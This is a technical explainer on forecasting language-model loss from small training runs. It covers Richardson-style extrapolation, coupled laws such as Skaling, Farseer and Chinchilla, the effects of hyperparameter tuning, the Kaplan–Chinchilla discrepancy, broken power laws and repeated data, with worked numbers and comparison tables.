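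Suppose the loss in nats is 1.8 + (1.2 + 0.1s)·10^(−s/6), where s counts tenfold steps from 10^19 FLOP. The first three runs end at 3.000, 2.686 and 2.450 nats. One elimination with exponent 1/6 gives floor estimates of 2.014 and 1.946, and a second with the same exponent gives the true floor, 1.800. A forecaster who expected the next exponent to be 1/3 would get 1.887 instead. At 10^25 FLOP, where the true loss is 1.980, the forecast is 1.980 if the second elimination reuses 1/6 and 2.015 if it uses 1/3.

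The two kinds of correction bias the observed exponent in opposite directions, at least when their coefficients are positive. With a faster-shrinking power, the exponent starts too high and falls. Here it starts too low, at 0.125, and would rise to 0.128 with a fourth run. That change is far smaller than the noise in an estimate from single runs.

A logarithmic term is also hard to distinguish from a slightly wrong exponent. Changing α by a small amount δ multiplies C^(−α) by roughly 1 − δ·ln C, which adds a term in C^(−α)·ln C. Cancelling the logarithm therefore loses as much precision as not knowing the exponent, and both have a noise factor of 9.9 in the running example.

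### Model size and data together

The Chinchilla law has separate terms for parameters and tokens, so it implies that a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same number of nats for every model size. Equivalently, the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero. Four runs are enough to check this in principle, by training a small and a large model on both a short and a long dataset and comparing how much each model gains from the longer one.

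In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) made the comparison across the 404 Farseer runs, which cover 25 model sizes from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and between 1 and 512 billion tokens. They fitted a quadratic surface to the runs nearest each point and calculated the mixed derivative from it. The estimates were non-zero across the grid and mostly negative, so larger models gained more from extra data. Such estimates are sensitive to noise, but others have found the same pattern by different methods. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who trained the Farseer models, saw it in the differences between neighbouring runs. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports it in the errors of a fitted Chinchilla law.

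Adding an interaction term, G·N^(−μ)·D^(−ν), as one would add the next term of a series, does not fix the formula. A negative mixed derivative requires a negative G, and Videau and colleagues estimate that the new term would shrink more slowly with N than the main model-size term. For large models trained on little data, the formula would then predict that adding parameters raises the loss.

They propose raising the whole sum to a power:

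L(N,D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This is the Skaling law, which reduces to the Chinchilla law when k = 1. When k is between 0 and 1, the mixed derivative is negative, and the loss still falls whenever N or D grows. The 2020 formula of Kaplan and colleagues also had an outer exponent, but it tied that exponent to the inner ones and had no floor.

The fitted k was 0.41 on the Farseer runs and 0.31 on SK-Grid, a second set that Videau and colleagues trained themselves. Both values are far below 1, so the observed data exponent changes with the amount of data. At a fixed model size, it is close to kβ when data are scarce and approaches β when they are plentiful. With the Farseer constants, it would rise from 0.16 to 0.39 as training continued, so elimination with a single weight would not cancel the data term throughout.

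The quantization model leads to a law of the same type. If both parameters and data limit how many skills a network can learn, the two limits combine before the loss is calculated. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write the resulting law as

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

where U is the number of different tokens in the training data. This is the Skaling law with particular inner exponents and k = α. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 100 to 400 million tokens, and used the smaller datasets to predict the losses on the largest. The typical error was 0.031 nats for the Chinchilla law and 0.015 for the skill-based law. A version with an adjustable transition between the two limits reduced it to 0.006. Repeating data so often is unusual in large training runs, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

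### How well the coupled laws extrapolate

Videau and colleagues fitted three laws to the smaller runs in each set and tested the fits on larger runs. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the total loss.

| Held-out runs | Chinchilla law | Farseer law | Skaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer data, larger models | 1.48 | 2.37 | 0.47 |
| Farseer data, more tokens | 1.98 | 4.13 | 0.88 |
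| Farseer data, larger in both | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| SK-Grid, larger models | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| SK-Grid, more tokens | 1.44 | 4.45 | 0.58 |
| SK-Grid, larger in both | 5.17 | 3.98 | 0.70 |

The rows for runs larger in both respects are the closest to a real forecast, and their results differ between the two datasets. The Skaling law reduced the error from 5.17% to 0.70% on SK-Grid, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on the Farseer data, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated fits. Both tests are small, with three held-out runs for SK-Grid and seven for Farseer. An error of 2.3% is also large for this purpose, since at the running example's target it would be 0.044 nats, over a third of the reducible loss.

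Another result suggests that the Skaling law isn't quite the right form for the Farseer data. When Videau and colleagues fitted it only to the low-compute edges of the grid (small models on any amount of data, and short runs at any model size), its error on the seven largest runs fell to 1.51%. A correct formula should not usually get worse when fitted to data that took ten times as much compute to produce, although the spread between fits was wide enough for chance to explain some of the difference. The Chinchilla law got much worse when fitted to the edges alone, with an error of 9.82%.

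In an independent test, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* fitted both laws to models of up to about a billion parameters and predicted the losses of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 0.0056 nats for the Skaling law and 0.0174 for the Chinchilla law, and the fitted k was again 0.41. However, Videau and colleagues found k between 0.77 and 0.90 on the original Chinchilla runs and on models trained on code, with little difference in accuracy between the two laws. They suggest that the choice of learning rates and batch sizes can change the apparent interaction, so some of it may come from the training recipe.

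The Farseer law, which Li and colleagues proposed with their data, is more flexible. It has nine constants and lets the coefficient and the exponent of the data term change with model size:

L(N,D) = U(N) + B(N)·D^(−A(N))

Their fitted formula gives a data exponent A(N) of 0.46 for a model with 100 million parameters, 0.31 at 1 billion and 0.21 at 6.4 billion. This decline agrees with the Skaling law in one respect. Under that law, a larger model should also show a lower exponent, because an amount of data that is plentiful for a small model is scarce for a large one.

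The model-size term is stranger. Li and colleagues found that the best fit for U(N), which includes any floor, was

U(N) = exp(−0.021·N^0.169 − 0.091)

This is a stretched exponential, which tends to zero and eventually shrinks faster than every power of N, so it has no power-law expansion for Richardson's method to use. Taken literally, the full formula implies that a large enough model would predict text almost perfectly. The difficulty remains even if that is false, because over the range of the data, a curve with no floor and no powers of N matched the model-size term to within 0.09%.

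Li and colleagues reported that this law predicted loss, measured in bits per character, with an average error of 0.50% on six held-out points, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters. The Chinchilla law's average error was 2.68%. The table above shows no such advantage. Videau and colleagues used a different fitting procedure because the original one needs evenly spaced runs, and they say that the formula is hard to fit. A law with nine constants may leave more room for the fitting method to affect the forecast.

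### Why a fixed ratio hides the interaction

Small runs that share one ratio of tokens to parameters avoid most of this. If the inner exponents α and β are equal, both terms inside the bracket shrink as C^(−α/2), and

L = E + (constant × C^(−α/2))^k = E + constant × C^(−kα/2)

The coupled law has become a single power of compute, which one elimination can cancel.

Compute-optimal runs give a single power even when α and β differ. Raising the bracket to the power k changes the loss but not the location of its minimum, so the compute exponent is k times the Chinchilla law's αβ/(α+β). For the OpenEuroLLM models the result is

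L(C) = 1.030 + 60.894·C^(−0.084)

The interaction still shows up in the fitted exponent and floor, though. The Chinchilla law fitted to the same runs gives a compute exponent of 0.13 and a floor of 1.42 nats. On SK-Grid, the two laws imply exponents of 0.16 and 0.10. Only the first is close to 1/6, the universal value Liu and Gore argue for, so even the evidence for a fixed exponent depends partly on the assumed form of the law.

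If the ratio is fixed and the inner exponents α and β differ slightly, the reducible loss is close to a power law but not exactly one. However far the forecaster extrapolates, its local exponent stays between kα/2 and kβ/2 and drifts towards the smaller value. With the SK-Grid constants (α = 0.73, β = 0.63, k = 0.31), that range is 0.098 to 0.113.

The effect on a forecast is small. In the running example, we can drop the correction term and replace the power law with a coupled law that has k = 0.4, α = 0.90 and β = 0.77, with the two inner terms equal at 10^19 FLOP. One elimination with an exponent of 1/6 then forecasts the loss at 10^25 FLOP to within 0.001 nats. If α is nearly twice β, at 1.10 and 0.57, the forecast is 2.002 nats, which is 0.012 above the true loss of 1.990.

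Measured losses support this. Videau and colleagues sorted Farseer runs into 14 groups by their ratio of tokens to parameters, held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, and predicted their losses from the others. For ratios between 10 and 40, fitting a separate power law with a floor to each ratio gave an average error of 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for the Skaling law, which was fitted to all the ratios at once, and 3.47% for the Chinchilla law. At more extreme ratios the Skaling law did better, with errors of about 0.4% compared with 0.9% to 1.3% for the separate power laws.

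This protection lasts only while the target run has the same tokens-per-parameter ratio as the small runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* shows that an interaction term makes runs at a single ratio more ambiguous, because the term's effect changes almost in proportion to the effects of model size and data.

The estimated best ratio of training tokens to parameters depends heavily on which law developers fit. For 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the Chinchilla law fitted to the Farseer data gives about 380 tokens per parameter, and the Skaling law gives between 20 and 40. Videau and colleagues also estimated the best ratio directly from the slopes of the loss surface and found that it falls as compute grows. Li and colleagues, using the Farseer law on their own runs, concluded that it rises.

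## Why all runs must follow the same training recipe

Every number in the first column of Romberg's table comes from the trapezoidal rule, and only the step h changes. Suppose we estimate the area under sin x but replace the eight-strip trapezoidal value with the more accurate Simpson's rule value, 2.000269, and combine it with the four-strip trapezoidal value as before. The result is (4 × 2.000269 − 1.896119)/3 = 2.034986, about 130 times further from the true area than Simpson's value. Elimination requires both approximations to contain the same error term, and Simpson's rule has no h² term to cancel.

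The same mistake is easy to make with training runs, because loss depends on much more than compute. The developer also chooses the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the batch size (how many tokens each update averages over), the schedule (how the learning rate rises during warm-up and later decays), the model's width and depth, and the training text. A poor choice leaves the loss higher than it could have been with the same compute.

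The rules for choosing settings have to stay the same across runs and suit every model size about equally well. Keeping the settings themselves identical is not enough, because a batch of half a million tokens may suit a large model but would give a small one trained on few tokens only a few hundred updates.

### What uneven tuning does to a forecast

The tuning gap is the difference between a run's loss and the lowest loss achievable with its compute. The table adds tuning gaps to the three small runs of the running example and omits the example's correction term. The target run at 10^25 FLOP is perfectly tuned, so its true loss is 1.920 nats.

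| Tuning gaps at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 (nats) | Forecast with exponent fixed at 1/6 | Forecast with exponent estimated from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.920 | 1.920 |
| 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 1.950 | 1.950 |
| 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 1.886 | 1.864 |
| 0.09, 0.03, 0.01 | 1.896 | 1.959 |

Equal gaps are nearly harmless. They raise the forecast by 0.03 nats, which is correct for a target with the same gap.

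In the third row, the smaller runs are worse tuned than the largest. This increases the drop in loss between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP from 0.261 to 0.281 nats, so the curve looks steeper than it is. The formula multiplies the extra 0.02 by 1.677 and forecasts a loss 0.034 nats too low. Reaching that loss would take about seven times the target's compute. With a fixed exponent and these two runs, the forecast is too low whenever poor tuning adds more than 1.6 times as much loss at 10^20 as at 10^21.

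Estimating the exponent can reverse the bias. In the last row, the gaps shrink threefold at each step, which both steepens and bends the curve. The observed exponent rises from 0.167 to 0.198, the estimated floor rises from 1.80 to 1.88, and the forecast is too high.

### How much tuning small models need

Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning it takes to see a scaling law. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, validated the laws at 67 and 134 million, and tested them at 268 million, eight times the largest fitted size. At each size they used random search, training with many randomly drawn configurations (combinations of settings) and keeping the best.

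With 4 configurations per scale, no law was visible. With 16, the badly tuned runs still added too much noise for a reliable fit. A law was clear at 64 but extrapolated poorly, and only 256 configurations gave an accurate one. The number needed presumably depends on how widely the developer searches, and a developer who already knows roughly which settings work would need fewer.

Other choices mattered less to whether the law appeared. It was recognisable, though imprecise, even without learning-rate decay. Choosing the best configuration separately for each combination of model size and token count halved the squared error on the test models, and decaying the learning rate cut it by 98%.

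Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 nats per token, far more than any gap in the table above. The chance that at least one of four random tries gets that close is 28% at the smaller size and 73% at the larger one. A developer who gives every size the same number of tries will tune the small models worse, which tilts the curve.

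Lourie and colleagues also estimate that, near the optimum, the expected tuning gap after M random tries shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Here γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in the space of settings that still affect the loss. As models grew, γ fell to about 1, where doubling the number of tries divides the gap by four. If γ were 4 for a small model, dividing the gap by four would take 16 times as many tries.

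### The Kaplan–Chinchilla disagreement

The best-known disagreement about scaling laws came largely from small runs that did not match the large ones. In 2020, Kaplan's group concluded that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann's group found an exponent of about 0.50, so parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. By then, the earlier result had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on.

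In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) closely imitated the set-up Kaplan's group used in 2020, then corrected it one step at a time. They used 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters, two datasets and over 900 training runs. Their starting point corresponds to the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's group found before adjusting for batch size.

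| Cumulative change | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 set-up | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The first correction is to count the compute used by the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's group left this layer out, understating compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

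The second concerns the warm-up, which lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size. For small models, that was at least as long as the ideal training run, so they had to train past that length to finish the warm-up. This made it look as if small models needed a lot of data and larger ones needed little extra. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

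Hoffmann's group had blamed learning-rate decay, but matching it to each run's length changed the exponent little. The last step, tuning batch size, learning rate and β₂ separately for each model size, closed the gap even with a constant learning rate. (β₂ controls how long the AdamW optimiser remembers the size of past gradients. Small batches have noisier gradients and need a longer memory.)

Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser by size lowered the loss significantly at small scales but only marginally at larger ones. The original set-up therefore had tuning gaps that shrank with compute, as in the lower rows of the first table. Learning-rate decay, by contrast, still helped at larger scales. A forecast from runs without decay may be fairly accurate for a target that also lacks it, but will be too high for a target that uses it.

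Extrapolation greatly magnifies the effect of the error in the exponent. At Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, the unadjusted 2020 law gives an optimum of about 3.8 trillion parameters and 26 billion tokens, whereas Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the law that Besiroglu's group refitted, the larger model's final loss would be 0.19 nats higher than Chinchilla's, and its reducible loss would be more than twice as large.

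Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put most of the discrepancy down to counting alone. Kaplan's group excluded embedding parameters, which store a vector for each token in the vocabulary. These grow in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the network grows as the cube of the width if depth increases in step. The fitted relation is

total parameters = N′ + 47,491·N′^(1/3)

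where N′ is the number of non-embedding parameters. By this formula, embeddings make up 83% of a model with a million non-embedding parameters, half of one with about 10 million, and under 5% of one with a billion.

Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla law to generate artificial training curves for model sizes like those in Kaplan's 2020 study, then analysed them without counting embedding parameters. The apparent exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

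The two papers give the causes different weight. In Porian and colleagues' RefinedWeb results, counting accounts for 0.13 of the total change of 0.34, while Pearce and Song found that the training schedule made only a small difference. This is partly because they were explaining different numbers. Porian and colleagues started near 0.88, while Pearce and Song tried to explain 0.73, a figure that Kaplan's group had already tried to correct for batch size. The amount attributed to each step may also depend on the order of the steps.

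How parameters are counted matters much less when forecasting loss from moderately sized models. Lourie and colleagues tried six definitions of the parameter count and got a reasonable scaling law with each. In the running example, with 20 tokens per parameter, leaving embeddings out of the count would understate compute by about 5% at 10^20 FLOP and 2% at 10^21. The forecast from one elimination would then be only 0.006 nats too high.

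Scaling-law fits are still sensitive to design choices under newer recipes. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained 22 models of up to 2 billion parameters with varied widths and depths. They used different subsets of over 4,000 checkpoints to fit the exponent relating the best model size to compute. When they traced the best models at each level of compute, checkpoints from the first 100 billion tokens gave 0.50. Halving the learning rate changed this only to 0.51, but decaying it to zero gave 0.60, and using only checkpoints after 120 billion tokens gave 0.80. Fitting the Chinchilla formula gave a narrower range, 0.67 to 0.75, but those values aren't necessarily right.

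### Carrying settings to a larger model

A developer can try hundreds of configurations on a small model but not on the target run, so the developer needs a rule for choosing the target's settings. Lourie and colleagues describe two approaches.

One way to use the same recipe for every run is to rescale the model so that the best settings stay the same at every size. The best-known version is the maximal update parametrisation. Each unit in a network adds up contributions from all m units in the layer below. If an update moves every weight by the same small amount in a helpful direction, the sum changes in proportion to m, so a learning rate that suits a narrow model is too high for a wide one. With optimisers such as AdamW, dividing the learning rate of the internal layers by m keeps the change in the sum the same at every width. McLeish and colleagues used a similar scheme, which adjusts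 the learning rate and initial weights for both size and shape.

The other option is to fit a scaling law to the training settings. Porian and colleagues searched over batch size, learning rate and β₂ for models with 5 to 108 million parameters, and ran a further check at 220 million. The best batch size and learning rate followed clear power laws in model size, which the team used to choose those settings for the larger models. The search used about as much compute as the scaling-law experiment it supported. A constant learning rate saved roughly the same amount of compute, because a single run could then provide losses at many token counts.

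Both approaches extrapolate, so both can fail at the target scale. But large models seem less sensitive to their settings. Lourie and colleagues tried many models of how the effect of settings changes with scale, and none worked consistently. Assuming no change was already a strong baseline. They suggest that many transfer methods work reasonably well because slightly wrong settings do so little harm to a larger model.

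However, their evidence stops at 268 million parameters, and it was weaker for the post-norm Transformer, one of the two architectures they compared. Post-norm became only slightly less sensitive as it grew, and many of its configurations got stuck near a worse loss. They tried about four times as many configurations for it as for pre-norm at the two smaller sizes, and still thought its scaling law would benefit from more tuning. Had they tuned both equally, the comparison would partly have measured how easy each architecture is to tune.

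A failed hyperparameter transfer affects a forecast differently from badly tuned small runs, because the target's tuning gap adds directly to its loss and the small runs show no sign of it.

### When the recipe improves along the way

Frontier developers keep improving their data, architectures and optimisers, often while their forecasting experiments are under way. In the simplest case, an improvement multiplies the effective compute of every run by the same factor. This lowers the coefficient A and leaves the floor and exponent unchanged.

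Even so, the forecast error depends on when the recipe changes. Suppose a developer finds a 20% efficiency gain in the running example. If they adopt it after all the small runs, the forecast is 1.920 nats and the target run ends at 1.916, a negligible difference. If they adopt it between the runs at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, the second run ends 0.017 nats lower than it would have without the gain. Elimination attributes this drop to compute and forecasts 1.875 nats, which is 0.041 too low.

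The remedy is to settle on a recipe and repeat the small runs with it. In the example, the two runs together use about 0.01% of the target run's compute, though retuning would multiply that.

Changes in data are harder to handle because they can change the loss floor too, and they appear to be the larger source of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. At that budget, the newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and the newer model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. They compared the models on fairly easy benchmarks because losses on one fixed test set would not fairly compare models trained on different text. Since the multipliers are based on benchmark results, they cannot go straight into a loss formula.

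Anthropic's figures suggest how much such changes matter at the frontier. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, lists the same loss on Anthropic's test data, 0.279, for three successive Sonnet models from 2024 and early 2025. Fable 5.2, released in 2026, reached 0.237, and an internal model reached 0.225 that November.

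Those points don't lie on a single compute curve, since each may reflect a different recipe. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Extrapolating from runs that follow different recipes can give a poor forecast, as OpenAI's published losses show. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models, measured on held-out text from the company's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Over the nine months after the change, the earlier line would have predicted a fall of about 0.017, while the later line gives 0.117.

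Some of the change could come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that tokenizers, datasets and training methods all affect the score, and relays a concern that the curve doesn't correct for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. thezvi doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI says the held-out dataset is small.

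Richardson's method estimates the loss that one recipe would reach with a given amount of compute. A correct forecast is only an upper limit on the best loss that anyone will reach with that compute, because a developer can always use that recipe. Predicting how far below that limit the field will get by a given date also requires forecasting improvements that nobody has made yet, and small runs of today's recipe contain no information about those.

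## When the curve changes beyond the fitted range

A forecast can fail even when every run follows the same recipe and the curve fits the small runs perfectly. One cause is a regime change, a change in what limits the loss, after which the earlier exponent or floor no longer describes the curve. If this happens at a larger scale than any of the small runs, their losses may show no sign of it.

The table extends the running example (floor 1.8, exponent 1/6, no correction term) in three ways. In the second column, the law stays the same. In the other two, the exponent of the reducible loss changes at 10^22 FLOP, to 1/12 in one and 1/4 in the other.

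| Compute (FLOP) | Exponent stays 1/6 | Exponent falls to 1/12 | Exponent rises to 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10^20 | 2.618 | 2.618 | 2.618 |
| 10^21 | 2.357 | 2.357 | 2.357 |
| 10^22 | 2.179 | 2.179 | 2.179 |
| 10^23 | 2.059 | 2.113 | 2.013 |
| 10^25 (target) | 1.920 | 2.013 | 1.867 |

The usual checks all pass. The observed exponent is 1/6, one elimination on the two smallest runs predicts the third exactly, and an extra run at 10^22 would fit too. The forecast for the target is 1.920 whether the exponent later holds, falls or rises. If it falls, the forecast is 0.093 nats too low, and the target run only reaches the loss forecast for a thirtieth of its compute. If it rises, the forecast is 0.053 nats too high. A run at 10^23, which uses 1% of the target run's compute, would reveal either change because its loss would differ from the forecast by about 0.05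 nats, far more than typical seed noise.

### The broken power law

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula for curves of this kind, borrowed from astrophysics. With one break, and compute as the measure of scale, it is

L(C) = a + b·C^(−c₀)·[1 + (C/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁·f)

Here a is the floor, b sets the height of the curve, c₀ is the exponent before the break, and d is the compute at which the break occurs. After the break the exponent is c₀ + c₁, so a negative c₁ means slower progress. A smaller f makes the break more sudden. Each further break multiplies the expression by another bracket with its own d, c₁ and f.

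Differentiating the logarithm of the reducible loss shows how the constants work together. Write u = (C/d)^(1/f). The exponent at compute C is then

c₀ + c₁·u/(1 + u)

Far below the break, u is nearly zero and the exponent is c₀. At the break, u = 1 and half the change in the exponent has happened. The change goes from 9% to 91% complete as u grows from 0.1 to 10, which spans 2f orders of magnitude of compute.

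A sum of two powers is a broken power law with a very gradual break. The running example with its correction term fits the formula exactly, with c₀ = 1/3, c₁ = −1/6, f = 6 and a break at 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP, so the transition is spread over twelve orders of magnitude. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* also calls its fit with two powers of compute a "broken power law". Richardson's method can handle such a break because both powers already contribute to the loss in the small runs.

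### When a break can be predicted

The small runs contain much less information about a sharper break. When the exponent falls to 1/12 and the break is smoothed with f = 1, the run at 10^21, a tenth of the way to the break, ends 0.004 nats higher than it would without the break. That is not much more than the seed noise of 0.0027 nats, and one elimination still forecasts a loss of 1.931 when the true loss is 2.013. With f = 1/4, which makes the break sharper, the same run moves by only about a millionth of a nat.

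Caballero's group met this limit when they trained transformers to add four-digit numbers, averaging over a thousand runs at each dataset size. The curve became much steeper at about 415 training examples, and they could extrapolate it accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720. They then simulated the fitted curve without noise, as if they had infinitely many runs, and still needed points up to 415. They conclude that nobody can currently extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the data. They also found that points from before an earlier sharp break are often useless for the fit, which is a risk for a forecaster who spaces the small runs widely to reduce noise.

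The formula extrapolates well when some runs are already near or past the break. In an extrapolation benchmark, it had the lowest error on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. But with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit alone is not evidence for the formula.

Five of the language tasks involved forecasting a language model's loss from its dataset size, and adding a break hardly helped on these. A power law without a floor was off by 0.6% to 1.7%. Adding a floor cut the error to between 0.03% and 0.17%, and adding a break as well left it between 0.04% and 0.10%.

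Extra constants also make a forecast less stable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a broken power law and a simpler formula predict accuracy, instead of loss, on twelve benchmarks. The simpler formula makes the negative logarithm of accuracy a power of compute, so it has two constants, while the broken law has six. The paper used models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted both formulas to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger.

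The average error in accuracy was 2.0 percentage points for the simple law and 2.5 for the broken one. Each law had the lower error on six benchmarks. On LAMBADA, the broken law's error was 0.4 points and the simple law's was 2.6, while on ARC-Easy the broken law's was 5.6 and the simple law's was 1.9. When Krajewski and colleagues moved the cut-off between fitted and predicted runs, the simple law was more robust on most benchmarks. A forecaster with no evidence of a break is probably better off using the simple law, though its forecast won't account for a break if one occurs.

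### Four scaling regions

One known cause of a break is a change in which resource is the bottleneck. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four regions by whether data or model size is the bottleneck and which of the two the developer increases.

| | Adding data | Widening the model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, plentiful data | Exponent 1 | Exponent usually below 1, set by the data |
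| Large model, scarce data | Exponent usually below 1, set by the data | Exponent 1 |

When either data or parameters limit the loss, increasing the limiting one gives what "Explaining Neural Scaling Laws" calls resolution-limited scaling. Sharma and Kaplan's argument about the data manifold then applies to data as well as to parameters, so both scaling exponents are proportional to 1/d, where d is the manifold's dimension.

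Increasing the resource that is already plentiful gives variance-limited scaling. As a model of fixed size trains on more data, its loss approaches the best value that its size allows. The remaining gap comes from random fluctuations in the finite sample, whose variance shrinks as 1/D. If the loss depends smoothly on these fluctuations, the gap also shrinks as 1/D, whatever the dataset. The same argument gives a gap of 1/width for a widening network on a fixed dataset. In both cases, the exponent of 1 describes a fast approach to a floor well above the irreducible loss.

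A developer who holds the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed has some protection against a change in the curve, because neither resource becomes plentiful relative to the other. If the developer instead trains ever larger models on one fixed dataset, the bottleneck shifts from model size to data, and both the exponent and the floor change as a result.

### Exponents that settle slowly

A subtler problem appears in the solvable model from *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, where the loss is, up to constant factors, a sum of four terms. One term falls with training time and another with model size, as in the Chinchilla law. The third depends on both, because the random features distort the important directions in the data, and the fourth comes from the noise of stochastic gradient descent. Different pairs of terms determine the compute-optimal curve in different "phases".

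These phases depend on how quickly the input features decline in strength and how quickly their relevance to the answer declines. Neither rate changes with compute, so training a larger model does not change the phase. However, in one phase gradient noise dominates only after an initial period, so small simulations may show a trade-off between the wrong pair of terms.

The exponents were also still changing at the largest sizes that a day on one A100 processor could reach, especially near the boundaries between phases. The paper calls this "a potential warning for empirically derived scaling laws". It suggests that about 1,000 parameters are enough if an error of 0.05 in the exponent is tolerable, but that error would be too large for a loss forecast. In the running example, an exponent 0.05 above 1/6 gives a forecast of 2.01 nats, and one 0.05 below gives 1.80 nats, which is the floor.

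### When the text runs out

Small runs can usually train on new text throughout. A large run may need more tokens than the developer has, so some must be repeated, and the Chinchilla law counts repeated tokens as if they were new. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues modified the law so that each further pass over the data counts for less. In their version, extra passes eventually stop lowering the predicted loss, but they never raise it.

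In practice they can do harm, because a model that sees the same text many times starts to memorise it (overfitting), and its loss on other text rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. They add a penalty to the Chinchilla law, which in its simplest form is

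P·R·N/U

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and P is a fitted constant. The run processes D = U(1 + R) tokens in total, so the penalty equals P·N·(D − U)/U². With many passes this is close to P·N·D/U², or P·C/(6U²). The penalty therefore grows roughly in proportion to compute, whereas every error term in Richardson's method shrinks. It is also exactly zero in any run that reads its text once, and no weighting of the small runs can cancel a term that none of them contains.

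Lovelace and colleagues tested the laws by training the models that each predicted would be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla law's optimum was 390 million parameters and 8 passes over the data, which gave a perplexity of 18.95. With twice the compute, its optimum was 700 million parameters and 10 passes, and the perplexity rose to 20.44, a 0.08-nat increase in loss. Their own law, a version with four fitted constants in the penalty, had its optimum for the larger budget at 2.2 billion parameters and only 3 passes, which gave a perplexity of 17.73.

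Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, keep the idea that repeated tokens are worth less but let their value depend on model size and on the number of unique tokens per parameter. They distinguish three regimes by what still lowers the loss: further passes over the data in the compute-bound regime, only fresh text in the data-bound regime, and only more parameters in the model-bound regime.

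Their fitted constants allow a rough estimate of what a forecaster would miss. Suppose a developer owns 5.8 billion tokens, just enough for one pass in a small run at 10^19 FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter. A target run at 10^21 FLOP with the same ratio needs ten passes. By their law it would end 0.10 nats higher than with fresh text. (The target would have 2.9 billion parameters, and the largest model they trained had 600 million, so this is itself an extrapolation.)

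*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) combines an overfitting term with an upper limit on the loss, set at the loss of a model that has learned nothing. Their law predicts the lowest loss reached during a run instead of the final loss, which hides some of the damage from overfitting. The table gives each law's typical error on the tenth or so of runs with the most compute, after fitting it to the rest. Errors are in the logarithm of the loss, so 0.01 is about 1%.

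| Runs | Chinchilla law | Muennighoff's law | Power law with two breaks | Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (single pass) | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.067 | 0.008 |
| Farseer (single pass) | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.104 | 0.005 |
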